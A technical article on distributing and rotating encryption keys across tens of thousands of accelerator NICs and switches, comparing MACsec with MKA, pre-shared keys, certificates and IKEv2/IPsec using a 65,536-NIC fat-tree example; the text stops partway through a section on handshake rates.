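# Key distribution and rotation for link encryption across thousands of accelerator nodes

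## Keys, packet counters and networks in an accelerator cluster

Link encryption protects data while it travels between machines. In an AI cluster, those machines contain accelerators, which are GPUs and similar processors that train and run models. The data includes pieces of model weights, gradients and intermediate results computed from users' prompts. Network hardware can encrypt this traffic at full speed once each device holds the right secret key. Key distribution means delivering keys to the devices, and key rotation means replacing them before they become unsafe. Both are harder in a large cluster because tens of thousands of devices need keys and a training job that runs for weeks cannot stop whenever a key expires.

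### Networks and devices

*Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of network that AI data centres usually have. The front-end network is the traditional data-centre network, which carries internal traffic and traffic to and from the outside world. The scale-up network connects accelerators within a server or rack, over distances of up to about 10 metres. The scale-out network, or back end, connects accelerators across the building over links of roughly 10 to 150 metres, at 400 Gb/s or more. One physical network can serve as both front end and back end.

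Two networks connect accelerators, and the scale-out network has far more endpoints than the scale-up network. *Ethernet fabrics for AI Networking* (Vaidya, 2026), a presentation from the chip maker Broadcom, puts scale-up networks at under 2,000 endpoints and scale-out networks at under 512,000. Most of the key-management problem is therefore in the scale-out network, but most of the traffic may not be. *Rail-only* (Wang, Ghobadi and colleagues, 2023) analysed the training of several GPT models on up to 3,072 GPUs and found that over 75% of the transmitted data came from tensor parallelism, which splits single operations across accelerators. That data stayed inside the servers, so encrypting only the scale-out network would have left it unencrypted.

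A network interface card (NIC) connects a server or an accelerator to the network. It splits outgoing data into packets and places incoming data in memory. A data processing unit (DPU) is a NIC with its own general-purpose processor. *Hypersparse Traffic Matrix Construction using GraphBLAS on a DPU* (2023) describes a set-up in which every inbound packet passed through the network interface of an embedded Arm processor. A DPU's processor can also run key-management software separately from the server's main operating system, which matters when the server's user is not its owner.

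Switches forward packets between NICs. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) does not class them as endpoints, because traffic neither starts nor ends at them. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's Ethernet design for AI clusters, in which switches choose a path for each packet within hundreds of nanoseconds. Switches may also mark packets to signal congestion, or cut off a packet's contents and forward only the header when a queue is full. Encryption has to leave enough information readable for switches to do these jobs.

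### Hop-by-hop and endpoint-to-endpoint encryption

Hop-by-hop encryption protects each cable separately. The device at one end encrypts the packet, and the device at the other end decrypts it, reads the header, and encrypts it again under the next cable's key. Someone who taps a cable can read nothing, not even the IP addresses. However, every switch handles the plaintext, so anyone who controls a switch can read and alter the packets that pass through it.

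With endpoint-to-endpoint encryption, the sending NIC encrypts the packet and only the receiving NIC decrypts it, so switches carry ciphertext and hold no traffic keys. Ultra Ethernet, an open standard for AI and high-performance networks, takes this approach and treats switches as untrusted. Hoefler and colleagues explain that congestion marks and packet trimming remain unauthenticated because switches make those changes without the key. An observer on the path also learns which NICs are exchanging traffic, how much and when.

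Endpoint encryption can also stop switches from adding up gradients in transit, which some do to reduce traffic. A switch must read the gradients to add them, so this technique requires either hop-by-hop link encryption or a switch that holds the endpoints' key. Operators can run both kinds of encryption at once, using endpoint encryption to protect the contents and link encryption to hide the addresses.

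### AES-GCM and the nonce

All the protocols considered here can encrypt with AES-GCM. AES is a block cipher, which uses a key to turn any 128-bit block into another that looks random. Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) is a method for applying AES to longer messages. *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is still the governing specification. NIST is revising it, but the *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) did not include a draft text.

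For each packet, the sender supplies the key and a nonce, also called an initialization vector (IV), which is normally 96 bits long. The hardware appends a 32-bit block counter to the nonce and encrypts successive counter values with AES to produce a keystream as long as the packet. It then combines the keystream with the plaintext by exclusive-or (XOR, bitwise addition without carrying) to produce the ciphertext. The receiver generates the same keystream and applies XOR again to recover the plaintext.

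This step alone does not protect against tampering, because flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted plaintext (Mouha and Dworkin, 2023, *Report on the Block Cipher Modes of Operation*). GCM therefore adds an authentication tag. To compute it, the sender treats the blocks of ciphertext and of any authenticated header as the coefficients of a polynomial, evaluates it at a secret value H, and masks the result with one more block of AES output. H depends only on the key, but the mask also depends on the nonce. The receiver recomputes the tag and discards the packet if the tags differ.

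Suppose that a sender uses one nonce for two packets under the same key. Both packets then get the same keystream, which cancels out when an attacker combines the two ciphertexts:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

Here C₁ and C₂ are the ciphertexts, P₁ and P₂ the plaintexts, and ⊕ is XOR. An attacker who knows or guesses one plaintext can compute the other. The two tags also have the same mask, so combining them leaves a polynomial equation in which H is the only unknown. For packets of 4,096 bytes, or 256 blocks, that equation has at most a few hundred solutions, and the attacker can narrow them down with a second repetition or by trying forgeries. The slide deck *GCM nonce reuse bugs* lists this as cryptographer Antoine Joux's "forbidden attack".

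Nonce reuse damages authentication more widely than secrecy. Only packets that share a nonce lose their secrecy, and the AES key stays hidden, but H is the same for every packet under the key. An attacker who has H can turn any captured packet into a forgery with a valid tag. If the attacker also knows the packet's plaintext, they can make the forgery decrypt to any text of the same length. In a training job, the receiving NIC could then accept altered gradients as genuine.

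Dworkin therefore limits the probability of a repeated nonce to 2⁻³² over the life of a key, and calls this rule almost as important as the secrecy of the key. Implementations usually comply by building the nonce from a fixed field that identifies the sending device, for which Dworkin suggests 32 bits, and a 64-bit counter that increases by one with each packet. Protocols generally carry all or part of the counter in the packet as the packet number (PN). Receivers can also use the PN to reject replays, which are old packets that an attacker has recorded and sent again. AES-GCM by itself does not detect replays.

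A NIC must not reuse a nonce under the same key. If it loses power and restarts its counter at zero under the old key, it will repeat nonces, so it must either resume from a safe stored counter value or get a new key. McGrew, one of GCM's two designers, notes that a simple counter is also not enough when several encryption engines use the same key. Two NICs that both start at zero will produce the same nonces unless another part of the nonce, or the key, differs between them.

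*AES-GCM-SIV* (Gueron, 2019) describes a variant of GCM that withstands accidental nonce repetition and recommends considering it where several encryptors share a key. Its encryption needs two passes over the data, so it ran at about two-thirds of AES-GCM's speed in measurements. Ordinary GCM needs one pass and can start sending a packet before the last byte has arrived, which suits a NIC, but key management must then ensure that nonces never repeat under the same key.

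### Fast encryption and slow key management

A 4,096-byte packet occupies an 800 Gb/s link for about 41 nanoseconds. Encryption has to keep up, so fixed circuits in the NIC or switch encrypt each packet with a key read from a table on the chip. Each table entry, called a security association (SA), holds the key, packet counter and related settings for one direction of traffic.

Key management software authenticates devices, checks which of them may communicate, creates or negotiates keys, and installs them in the table. A decision about a customer's access may stay in force for days. Exchanging messages between two devices takes milliseconds or more, and in one millisecond an 800 Gb/s NIC can send 100 megabytes, too much to hold back while software fetches a key. Keys therefore have to be in place before the first packet that needs them, and the receiver must have a replacement key ready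 before the sender switches to it.

### Root, wrapping and traffic keys

The key that encrypts packets is called a traffic key. It needs protection while it travels over a network to a NIC. RFC 5297, an internet standards document from the Network Working Group, notes that key distribution protocols have sometimes protected keys incorrectly. The common remedy is a wrapping key, which is used only to encrypt other keys for delivery or storage. NIST specifies separate cipher modes for this purpose.

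A root key sits above these keys. It is long-lived and protects or generates them. In one arrangement, a key manager creates keys and decides which devices receive them. It makes a random traffic key for two NICs and sends each a copy encrypted under that NIC's wrapping key. The root key encrypts the stored wrapping keys. In another arrangement, the device computes the traffic key instead of receiving it. It uses a key derivation function (KDF), which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, to derive the traffic key from a root key and a label, such as an address.

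In such a hierarchy, a stolen traffic key exposes the packets encrypted under it, but not the root key or the root's other descendants. A thief who has the root key can derive every key below it, or unwrap any key they have an encrypted copy of. This is the reason to keep root keys in few places and use them rarely, while traffic keys are stored in thousands of NICs.

### An example cluster

We can compare the ways of assigning keys using an example cluster with one 800 Gb/s NIC per accelerator and 64-port switches that run at the same speed per port. *I've Got 99 Problems But FLOPS Ain't One* (2024) gives this port count and speed for the largest switches of its time. The network is a three-tier fat tree, a layout in which every tier has enough capacity for all NICs to send at full speed.

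Al-Fares, Loukissas and Vahdat (2008), in *A Scalable, Commodity Data Center Network Architecture*, give the construction for switches with k ports. There are k groups called pods, each with k/2 edge switches and k/2 aggregation switches, and (k/2)² core switches join the pods. The network supports k³/4 endpoints. With k = 64 that makes:

- 65,536 NICs, the figure that Cano, Brinza and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme-Scale Interconnection Networks*, also give for this design
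- 5,120 switches: 2,048 edge, 2,048 aggregation and 1,024 core
- 196,608 links: 65,536 from NICs to edge switches, 65,536 from edge to aggregation switches, and 65,536 from there to the core

A packet between pods crosses six links and five switches. Under hop-by-hop encryption the network encrypts it six times, and five switches handle it in plaintext. Load balancing can spread successive packets of one message across the 1,024 core switches, so nearly every device in the network must be trustworthy.

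| Scope of a key | Needed across the cluster | Stored by one NIC | Stored by one switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 196,608 key agreements | Keys for 1 link | Keys for 64 links |
| One pair of NICs | 2,147,450,880 pairs | Keys for 65,535 peers | None |
| All NICs | 1 key, delivered 65,536 times | 1 key | None |

There are 65,536 × 65,535 / 2, or about 2.1 billion, pairs of NICs. With a separate 256-bit key for each direction, a NIC ready to talk to all the others would store about 4.2 megabytes of keys, excluding counters and settings. A single group key needs almost no storage, but 65,536 encryptors would share it and would have to avoid using each other's nonces.

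Newer clusters change the number of links more than the number of NIC pairs. Khashab and colleagues describe splitting an 800 Gb/s NIC into four 200 Gb/s ports, each attached to a separate network, or plane. If every link ran at 200 Gb/s, four two-tier planes for 65,536 NICs would have 524,288 links, over two and a half times as many as in the example, but the same number of NIC pairs.

Real jobs use only a fraction of those pairs. In the dense models that Wang and colleagues studied, over 99% of GPU pairs exchanged nothing, and *ChipLight* (2026) also describes training traffic as highly sparse and regular. At 3,072 GPUs, each GPU would have fewer than 31 partners on average. With the same number of partners per GPU, the example cluster would need keys for about a million pairs, or about 0.05% of the total. This estimate is rough because the number of partners depends on how the job divides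 its work. But that division is known in advance, and according to *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025), it determines which GPUs communicate. A key manager that can read the job's configuration could therefore prepare the right keys before the job starts.

Mixture-of-experts models complicate key distribution. They route each piece of text to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts, which sit on different accelerators. Wang and colleagues modelled one such job with 128 experts on 128 GPUs and, assuming an even spread of work, all 8,128 pairs of GPUs exchanged data. Xu and colleagues note that in practice the load is uneven and shifts as the model runs. Any pair in the group may therefore need a key at short notice.

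Schemes for assigning and delivering keys differ in who may receive a key, how much state each device must store, when the key must change, and what a stolen key exposes. The cabling determines who receives the key for a link, but someone has to decide which NICs belong together in a pair or group. Scarce on-chip memory may rule out a scheme that looks safest in theory. Packet counts eventually force a key change, and a restart or the departure of a group member can also force one. A stolen key may expose the traffic on one cable, the exchanges between two NICs, or everything that 65,536 NICs send each other.

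## A key for each link: 802.1X and MACsec Key Agreement

MACsec, the Ethernet encryption standard IEEE 802.1AE, uses a separate traffic key for each cable, the narrowest scope a traffic key can have. The devices at the two ends of the cable share this key, called the secure association key (SAK).

MACsec only encrypts, so a companion standard, 802.1X-2020 (IEEE, 2020), specifies how the two devices authenticate each other and agree on a SAK. Authentication gives both devices a root key for the link, the connectivity association key (CAK). The MACsec Key Agreement (MKA) protocol then uses the CAK to deliver successive SAKs while the link is up. Operators can instead skip authentication and configure the CAK manually on both devices.

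### Authenticating a NIC

When a NIC connects to an edge switch under 802.1X, the NIC is the supplicant, which requests access. The switch port is the authenticator, which blocks ordinary traffic until the NIC is approved. A separate authentication server normally grants approval, so an operator can keep the list of permitted devices in one place. The messages follow the Extensible Authentication Protocol (EAP). They cross the cable in Ethernet frames, and the switch relays them to the server, typically over the RADIUS protocol.

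EAP supports many ways of proving identity. EAP-TLS uses certificates, as secure websites do, but here both sides must present one:

1. The switch asks for the NIC's identity and forwards the answer to the server.
2. The server starts EAP-TLS, and the NIC replies with the algorithms it supports.
3. The server sends its certificate and a temporary public key, and asks for the NIC's certificate.
4. The NIC checks the server's certificate. It then sends its own certificate and temporary public key, and signs the conversation with its private key.
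5. The server checks the certificate and the signature. Both sides compute a shared secret from the temporary keys, confirm that they have the same one, and the server reports success.

In IEEE's example this takes nine frames on the cable. The NIC and the server now share a master session key (MSK) of at least 64 bytes. The switch only relayed the messages, so it does not have the MSK. The server sends it to the switch over RADIUS, encrypted under a secret that the server shares with that switch. MKA needs only the first 16 or 32 bytes of the MSK.

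### Deriving the CAK and its two working keys

The NIC and the switch each compute the CAK from the MSK. The standard's KDF uses AES-CMAC, a function that turns a key and an input of any length into 128 bits:

KDF(K, label, context, length) = the first *length* bits of T₁ ‖ T₂ ‖ …

Tᵢ = AES-CMAC(K, i ‖ label ‖ 0x00 ‖ context ‖ length)

The symbol ‖ joins strings end to end. A 128-bit key needs only T₁, and a 256-bit key needs T₁ and T₂. The CAK and its name, the CKN, are:

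- CAK = KDF(MSK, "IEEE8021 EAP CAK", mac₁ ‖ mac₂, 128 or 256)
- CKN = KDF(MSK, "IEEE8021 EAP CKN", session ID ‖ mac₁ ‖ mac₂, 128)

Here MSK means only the first 16 or 32 bytes of the full MSK, depending on the size of the CAK. The values mac₁ and mac₂ are the hardware addresses of the two ports, with the lower one first so that both ends get the same result. The CKN is not secret. Every MKA message carries it so that the receiver can select the right CAK.

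MKA does not use the CAK to protect messages directly. It derives two more keys, using the first 16 bytes of the CKN as context:

- ICK = KDF(CAK, "IEEE8021 ICK", CKN, 128 or 256)
- KEK = KDF(CAK, "IEEE8021 KEK", CKN, 128 or 256)

The ICK authenticates MKA messages, and the KEK wraps SAKs. Qualcomm Atheros' *IEEE 802.1X-2010 Key Hierarchy* (2013), a source file from the open-source program wpa_supplicant, implements the same derivations for the 2010 edition of the standard, so these formulas have been stable for years.

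### Proving liveness and delivering the SAK

One of the two devices acts as key server and creates the SAKs for that cable. This role is separate from the key manager, which serves the whole cluster. If the CAK came from EAP, the switch is the key server because it was the authenticator. Otherwise, the device with the lower configured priority, from 0 to 255, becomes key server. If the priorities are equal, the device whose port has the lower identifier takes the role. IEEE recommends a priority of 16 for links between switches, and 255 marks a device that must never be key server.

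Each device starts MKA by choosing a random 96-bit member identifier and setting a message number to 1. It includes both in every message and adds a tag computed with the ICK. The exchange between a switch and a NIC can then be as short as this:

1. The switch sends its identifier and message number.
2. The NIC checks the tag, then replies with its own identifier and a copy of the switch's.
3. The switch finds its own identifier in an authentic reply, so it knows that the NIC holds the CAK and is responding now. It creates a SAK and sends it, wrapped, with a copy of the NIC's identifier.
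4. The NIC finds its identifier in turn, unwraps and installs the SAK, and reports that it is ready.

The copied identifiers let the NIC reject replayed messages, because an authentic MKA message that an attacker recorded last week cannot contain a random number the NIC chose a moment ago.

The key server can take the SAK straight from its random number generator, but IEEE recommends deriving it:

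SAK = KDF(CAK, "IEEE8021 SAK", N ‖ member identifiers ‖ key number, 128 or 256)

N is a secret random value, as long as the SAK, that the key server generates for each SAK. The member identifiers come from both devices, so they add some protection if the key server's random number generator is weak. The NIC does not know N, so it cannot compute the SAK and the switch has to send it. The switch encrypts the SAK under the KEK with AES Key Wrap, a cipher mode made for encrypting keys. The rest of the message is unencrypted. Seaman (2025) explains in *MKA optimization for group CAs* that this was deliberate, so that network administrators can diagnose a link without having its CAK.

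The random identifiers also keep a NIC that has lost its packet counter from reusing its old SAK. The NIC must choose a new member identifier whenever it restarts, so the key server treats it as a new member and issues a fresh SAK. The key server also issues a fresh SAK before the packet numbers run out.

These are the main timers in the standard:

| Timer | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hello time | 2.0 s | Interval between routine MKA messages |
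| Bounded hello time | 0.5 s | Shorter interval for links that must detect data delayed by more than 2 s |
| Life time | 6.0 s | Silence after which a device drops its peer |
| Suspension limit | 120 s | Longest planned pause in MKA, for example for a software upgrade, while data continues under the current SAK |
| Wait after failed authentication | 60 s by default | Delay before the next EAP attempt |
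| Reauthentication period | 3,600 s by default | Interval between repeat authentications, if the operator turns them on |

Devices also send a message whenever they have new information, so the opening exchange need not wait for the two-second timer. IEEE's design requires MKA to supply the necessary keys within 8 seconds once frames are arriving reliably, whatever the devices' previous state. The routine load is small. A 64-port switch with one MKA session per port sends 32 messages a second, or 128 with the shorter interval.

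### Pre-shared keys, key chains and certificates

An operator can type the CAK and CKN into both devices, or have a configuration system push them. A CAK installed this way is a pre-shared key, and holding it is a device's only proof of identity. The link then needs no authentication server, but the key stays in use until someone replaces it. The standard forbids devices to reveal a CAK in response to a management request. It also requires a way to block the creation of CAKs through the management interface, since an attacker with access could add their own.

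A key chain is a list of pre-shared keys with start times. In Nokia's SR Linux switch software, each entry has a CAK, a CKN and a start time, and the documentation, *MACsec*, recommends spacing entries at least a minute apart. Both ends must have the same entry active at the same time, so a chain depends on accurate clocks as well as correct keys. If a new entry fails to establish an MKA session, the previous one times out after 20 seconds and the link moves to a fallback chain. The fallback chain's MKA session runs in the background but distributes a SAK only when the main chain fails. This prevents an outage, but the fallback chain holds a single CAK that never expires, so each link keeps a key that the schedule never replaces.

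With certificates, each device keeps one private key and gets a new CAK every time it authenticates. A technician can move a NIC to another port without anyone editing keys, but a new link needs the authentication server. Hourly reauthentication of all 65,536 NICs in the example cluster would add about 18 authentications a second to the server's load. Traffic can continue during reauthentication because a device can run MKA under the old and new CAKs at once.

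| Source of the CAK | What the operator manages in the example cluster | What a link needs in order to start | When the CAK changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-shared key | 196,608 CAKs, each on two devices | The two devices | When someone replaces it at both ends |
| Key chain | 196,608 lists of CAKs, each on two devices | The two devices and accurate clocks | At the scheduled times |
| Certificates | 70,656 devices, each with its own private key | The authentication server or a stored CAK | At each new authentication |

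### Why links between switches usually have pre-shared keys

In the example cluster, 131,072 links connect one switch to another. The main argument for using pre-shared keys on these links is that the path to the authentication server may run over them. After a power failure, a switch that needs the server to open its links may be unable to reach the server until those links are open. IEEE calls this a "chicken and egg" scenario and says such links should be able to resume without central services.

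Two switches also have no natural supplicant or authenticator. Each can play both roles, but the pair may then complete two authentications, and MKA has to choose between the results. Pre-shared keys avoid this, and they suit links that rarely change and may have to run unattended for years without interruption.

IEEE's reasoning assumes that each device may have only a few such links, which makes local configuration practical. In the example cluster, every aggregation and core switch has 64. If the NIC links use pre-shared keys too, the key manager must create 196,608 CAKs and install each one twice, for 393,216 installations. At 256 bits each, the CAKs for the whole cluster take up only about 6.3 megabytes. Replacing every CAK once a month means changing one about every 13 seconds, which software can easily do.

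Keeping the two ends consistent is harder. If one change in 10,000 left the ends with different keys, each monthly round would break about 20 links, unless a fallback key kept them running. Using one CKN for two different CAKs also stops a link from working, and IEEE warns that operators may mistake this error for an attack.

The key manager also needs an accurate map of the cabling. If a technician swaps two cables, the keys no longer match and both links stay down. This helps detect wiring mistakes, but it makes routine repairs depend on the key database. A replacement switch needs 64 CAKs before it can carry traffic, and unless the operator reuses the old ones, up to 64 neighbouring devices need new keys as well.

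Separate CAKs are worth the extra administration, provided that software generates and installs them. A single CAK for the whole cluster would remove most of this work, and the SAKs would still differ from link to link because each key server generates its own random values. But every device would hold the key that unwraps every SAK, so a thief who extracted it from one NIC could read the traffic on any cable whose MKA messages they had recorded.

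### How switches and NICs configure MKA

On Nokia's switches, an operator defines a key chain and an MKA policy, then attaches both to an interface. OpenConfig, a set of vendor-neutral configuration models, uses a similar arrangement, which lets one key manager work with switches from several makers. SONiC, an open-source operating system for switches, runs a version of wpa_supplicant for MKA. Operators put a CAK and CKN in a named profile, optionally with a fallback pair, and assign the profile to ports.

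Linux hosts can run wpa_supplicant too. It runs the MKA exchange and gives the SAK to the kernel, which can pass the key to a NIC that supports MACsec in hardware. On a DPU, the same software can run on the embedded processor, which keeps the CAK away from the host's user.

These systems differ in what they do when MKA fails. If an operator disables the active key on a Nokia switch, the switch discards traffic rather than sending it unencrypted. An operator with a mix of devices has to check how each one is configured to behave.

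### Groups of devices that share a CAK

MKA can also serve more than two devices. A connectivity association is the set of devices that hold the same CAK on one local network. To form a group, the key server first sets up a separate CAK with each member. It then generates a random group CAK and sends it to each member, wrapped under that member's own KEK. All members then derive the same ICK and KEK and receive the same SAKs.

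Each cable in a fat tree has only two ends, so ordinary MACsec there does not need groups. Groups become possible if a switch forwards MACsec frames without decrypting them. For example, the 32 NICs below one edge switch could form a group and share one SAK. MACsec keeps their nonces distinct by including a sender identifier in each one. With 32-bit packet numbers, this identifier contains the port's hardware address, so MKA checks for duplicate addresses before it enables transmission.

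Groups cannot grow very large. IEEE designed MKA for 30 participants. Seaman, writing in a personal capacity for the IEEE group that maintains the standard, puts the hard limit at just under 100, because each member's message must list all the others at 16 bytes each. A member of a group that size would have to check about 50 messages a second. Seaman notes that he is not recommending sharing a SAK so widely.

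The load is worst when many devices start together, as they do when power returns to a rack. MKA issues a fresh SAK when a member joins, and every existing member must install it. If 32 NICs joined a key server one by one and each arrival triggered a new SAK, the NICs would install a total of 1 + 2 + … + 32 = 528 keys. They would install only 32 if the key server waited for all of them to join and then issued one SAK. The standard already forces some batching by requiring the key server to leave 6 seconds between SAKs while other devices are waiting to join.

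Seaman suggests going further. If a key server knows when to expect its members, how many there are or, ideally, their addresses, it can time the first SAK to include them all. While it waits, it can repeat one message unchanged to avoid computing a new tag each time. Ordinary members can skip checking each other's messages as long as they check the key server's and don't act on unchecked ones. Neither shortcut gives an attacker new powers, because MKA's threat model already includes an attacker who can block and replay frames. But members that skip these checks no longer report which peers they can receive messages from, so administrators lose a useful sign of broken connections.

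Another proposal is to send the wrapped SAK early. Members could unwrap it and prepare their hardware while MKA is still establishing who is present, then start using it when the key server publishes the list of members. This would need new message fields and a new version of MKA.

The most ambitious idea is to keep the same SAK when membership changes. In MACsec's modes with 64-bit packet numbers, the nonce also depends on the number that MKA gives each key. The key server could therefore distribute the old SAK under a new number, which would give every sender a fresh set of nonces. Members would recognise the repeated key and skip unwrapping it. Existing message formats allow this, but the standard currently forbids it, and Seaman says the change should go through standardization first. That caution is sensible because the change relaxes the rule that prevents nonce reuse.

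These proposals do little for ordinary two-ended links, where each port has one peer and needs about four messages, however many other ports are starting up. They matter if operators choose to run groups within a rack, but the limit of about 100 members still rules out a single group for the whole cluster.

### MACsec across several routers

Ordinary MACsec encryption ends at every router, because the router has to read the IP header. *MACsec Enhanced* (Bidgoli, Clayton and colleagues, 2026), written by people from Nokia, Broadcom, Red Hat and three telecommunications operators, proposes changing this. It points out that hop-by-hop encryption requires MACsec hardware in every router, and that someone could copy decrypted traffic to an unprotected port inside a router.

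The proposal starts encryption further into the packet. It leaves the IP header, or the MPLS labels that many operators use in its place, readable and outside the integrity check, so routers along the way can forward the packet without a key. Only the router at the far end decrypts it. MKA messages normally travel in Ethernet frames that routers do not forward, so the proposal puts them inside IP and UDP packets to let two distant routers agree on a SAK. The rest of MKA stays almost unchanged.

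If a router spreads one flow over several ports, several encryption engines share the same SAK and must not use the same packet number. According to Bidgoli and colleagues, existing systems coordinate the engines in software, which has only about five seconds to do so at 400 Gb/s. They would prefer to carry a 64-bit packet number in each packet and use its top bits to identify the engine, but they concede that the larger field may be hard to standardize.

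An AI cluster would have this problem at every edge switch, since each has 32 uplinks and load balancing uses them all. If each uplink had its own engine, the engine number would take five bits, leaving 59 bits for counting packets.

Under the proposal, encryption between every pair of the 2,048 edge switches would need 2,096,128 key agreements, over ten times the number of links but about a thousandth of the number of NIC pairs. Aggregation and core switches would hold no traffic keys. Edge switches would still see plaintext, and the cables connecting them to the NICs would need separate protection. Bidgoli and colleagues report that most of the changes already work in existing networks, but these are operators' networks, and the document is a proposal to IEEE. For a new cluster whose NICs can encrypt, endpoint encryption removes more devices from the trusted set than this proposal would.

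### A row restarts while the authentication server is down

Suppose power fails in one pod of the example cluster, a row of racks with 1,024 NICs, 64 switches and 3,072 links, including those to the core. Links between switches use pre-shared keys, and NICs authenticate with EAP-TLS. When power returns, the authentication server is unreachable.

The 2,048 links between switches recover by themselves. Each pair of switches still has its CAK, so it runs the short MKA exchange and starts encrypting within seconds of both switches being ready. The rest of the cluster is unaffected, because links that are already up keep their CAKs and MKA continues to supply SAKs without the server.

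The problem is with the NIC links, where the standard's default is to stop after two attempts time out and leave the next step to the switch's control software. Arista switches, as Kumar (2022) described them, block all traffic on the port by default, so all 1,024 accelerators stay offline. A training job that spans several pods would also stop, because the remaining accelerators cannot finish a step without them.

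IEEE's standard also lets an operator allow unauthenticated traffic, either immediately or after authentication has failed. The NIC must permit it too, or it will block the link from its own end. The job could then restart, but anyone who tapped a NIC cable could read the gradients, and anyone who plugged in a device could send traffic. An attacker could also use this setting to switch off encryption, just by cutting off the authentication server and then interrupting a link.

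Two other options keep the traffic encrypted. In the first, a switch and a NIC store the CAK from their last successful authentication and use it to start MKA at once, while the switch keeps trying the server in the background. This works after a power failure only if both devices keep the CAK in non-volatile storage. There is also a risk that the server has withdrawn the NIC's permission since the CAK was issued, which the switch would not know. Limiting the age of stored CAKs reduces that risk but blocks NICs after a long outage. The second option is a pre-shared fallback key for each NIC link, which always works but brings back the administration that certificates were meant to avoid.

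For a cluster that relies on MACsec to protect its data, stored CAKs that expire are the better default, and blocking traffic is the last resort. Sending traffic without MACsec encryption is defensible only where the NICs encrypt it end to end. Even then, the operator should raise an alarm, because the links will appear to work normally.

Operators can make the outage less likely by running several authentication servers and reaching them over a management network that does not depend on the links being authenticated. The servers also need enough capacity to readmit NICs quickly after an outage. At an assumed 500 authentications a second, they would readmit the pod's 1,024 NICs in about two seconds, but readmitting all 65,536 after a full restart would take more than two minutes.

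## A key for each pair of endpoints: IKEv2 and IPsec

When NICs encrypt end to end, each pair can have its own keys. IPsec, the standard way of encrypting IP packets, supports this. The Internet Key Exchange protocol, version 2 (IKEv2), lets two endpoints authenticate each other and agree on keys. They then send data in IPsec's encrypted packet format, Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP). With certificates, the endpoints can check each other's identity themselves, so the handshake, unlike an 802.1X login, does not depend on a live authentication server.

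### Setting up a pair

Kaufman (2014), in *RFC 7296*, specifies a handshake that normally takes four messages. The first two make up the IKE_SA_INIT exchange and the last two the IKE_AUTH exchange:

1. The initiator lists the algorithms it supports and sends a random number, Nᵢ, and a temporary public value for Diffie-Hellman, a method of computing a shared secret from values exchanged in the open.
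2. The responder chooses the algorithms and sends its own random number, Nᵣ, and temporary public value. Both ends can now compute the same secret, which an eavesdropper cannot.
3. The initiator sends its identity, usually with a certificate, and a signature that covers its first message. It also proposes algorithms and addresses for the first IPsec associations.
4. The responder sends its own identity, certificate and signature, and accepts a proposal.

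The ends encrypt messages 3 and 4 with keys from the first exchange. IKEv2 calls Nᵢ and Nᵣ nonces, but they have nothing to do with the AES-GCM nonce. Both ends compute:

SKEYSEED = prf(Nᵢ ‖ Nᵣ, g^ir)

SK_d ‖ SK_a ‖ SK_e ‖ … = prf+(SKEYSEED, Nᵢ ‖ Nᵣ ‖ SPIᵢ ‖ SPIᵣ)

Here g^ir is the Diffie-Hellman secret, prf is a keyed one-way function, and prf+ repeats it to produce as many bytes as the ends need. SPIᵢ and SPIᵣ identify the IKE session. SK_e and SK_a encrypt and authenticate the session's later messages, with a separate pair of keys for each direction. SK_d is the root key for this pair of endpoints, and the traffic keys come from it:

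traffic keys = prf+(SK_d, Nᵢ ‖ Nᵣ)

With AES-256-GCM, each direction takes 36 bytes of this output, 32 for the traffic key and 4 for the fixed part of the nonce.

Either end can later start a CREATE_CHILD_SA exchange to add IPsec associations, which IKEv2 calls child SAs, or to replace old ones. It takes two messages and no signatures, because the ends have already authenticated each other. Both send fresh random numbers, and they can also repeat the Diffie-Hellman exchange. In that case the new secret goes into the formula:

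traffic keys = prf+(SK_d, g^ir (new) ‖ Nᵢ ‖ Nᵣ)

Forward secrecy comes from the temporary Diffie-Hellman values. The long-lived private key only signs messages, so someone who steals it next year cannot decrypt traffic recorded today, provided both ends have deleted their temporary values and the keys derived from them. The optional second exchange extends this protection to the theft of SK_d. Without it, a thief who copies the session's keys from a NIC's processor can compute every traffic key the session produces.

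### What the processor does and what the NIC stores

IKEv2 runs in software, such as the open-source program strongSwan, on the host's processor or a DPU's embedded processor. The software performs the Diffie-Hellman and signature operations, then installs two associations for each peer in the NIC, one per direction.

*A YANG Data Model for IPsec Flow Protection Based on Software-Defined Networking* (RFC 9061) lists what an association contains. Each association has a 32-bit security parameter index (SPI), which the sender puts in every packet so that the receiver can find the right entry. It also has the key, the addresses the association applies to, a packet counter, limits on time, bytes and packets, and a replay window that records which recent packet numbers have already arrived.

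Packed tightly, these fields take roughly 150 bytes. The default replay window covers only 64 packets, and 64 packets of 4,096 bytes cross an 800 Gb/s link in 2.6 microseconds. Load balancing over many paths can easily delay a genuine packet by more than that, and the receiver would then discard it as too old. To tolerate 100 microseconds of reordering at full speed, the window must track about 2,400 packets, which takes about 300 bytes at one bit each. The total is then about 600 bytes per peer, counting both directions.

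A NIC in a full mesh of the example cluster would need 131,070 associations, or about 39 megabytes, which may be feasible. *Designing Transport-Level Encryption for Datacenter Networks* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2024) states that NICs can keep millions of active contexts for TLS, the protocol that secures websites, moving them in and out of a cache with little effect on sending. An IPsec entry with a large replay window takes more room than a TLS context, so an operator would still have to test the limit for a particular NIC.

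### Handshake rates and the time to start a job

Public figures for strongSwan's handshake rate are old and differ widely. *Very slow IPsec tunnel setup rate using load tester plugin (strongswan 5.0.4)* (Dwibedy, 2013) reported 5 to 6 handshakes a second while setting up 10,000 tunnels with no traffic and logging turned off. The same post cites a 2009 measurement of over 200 a second, with one IKE session and one child SA per handshake.

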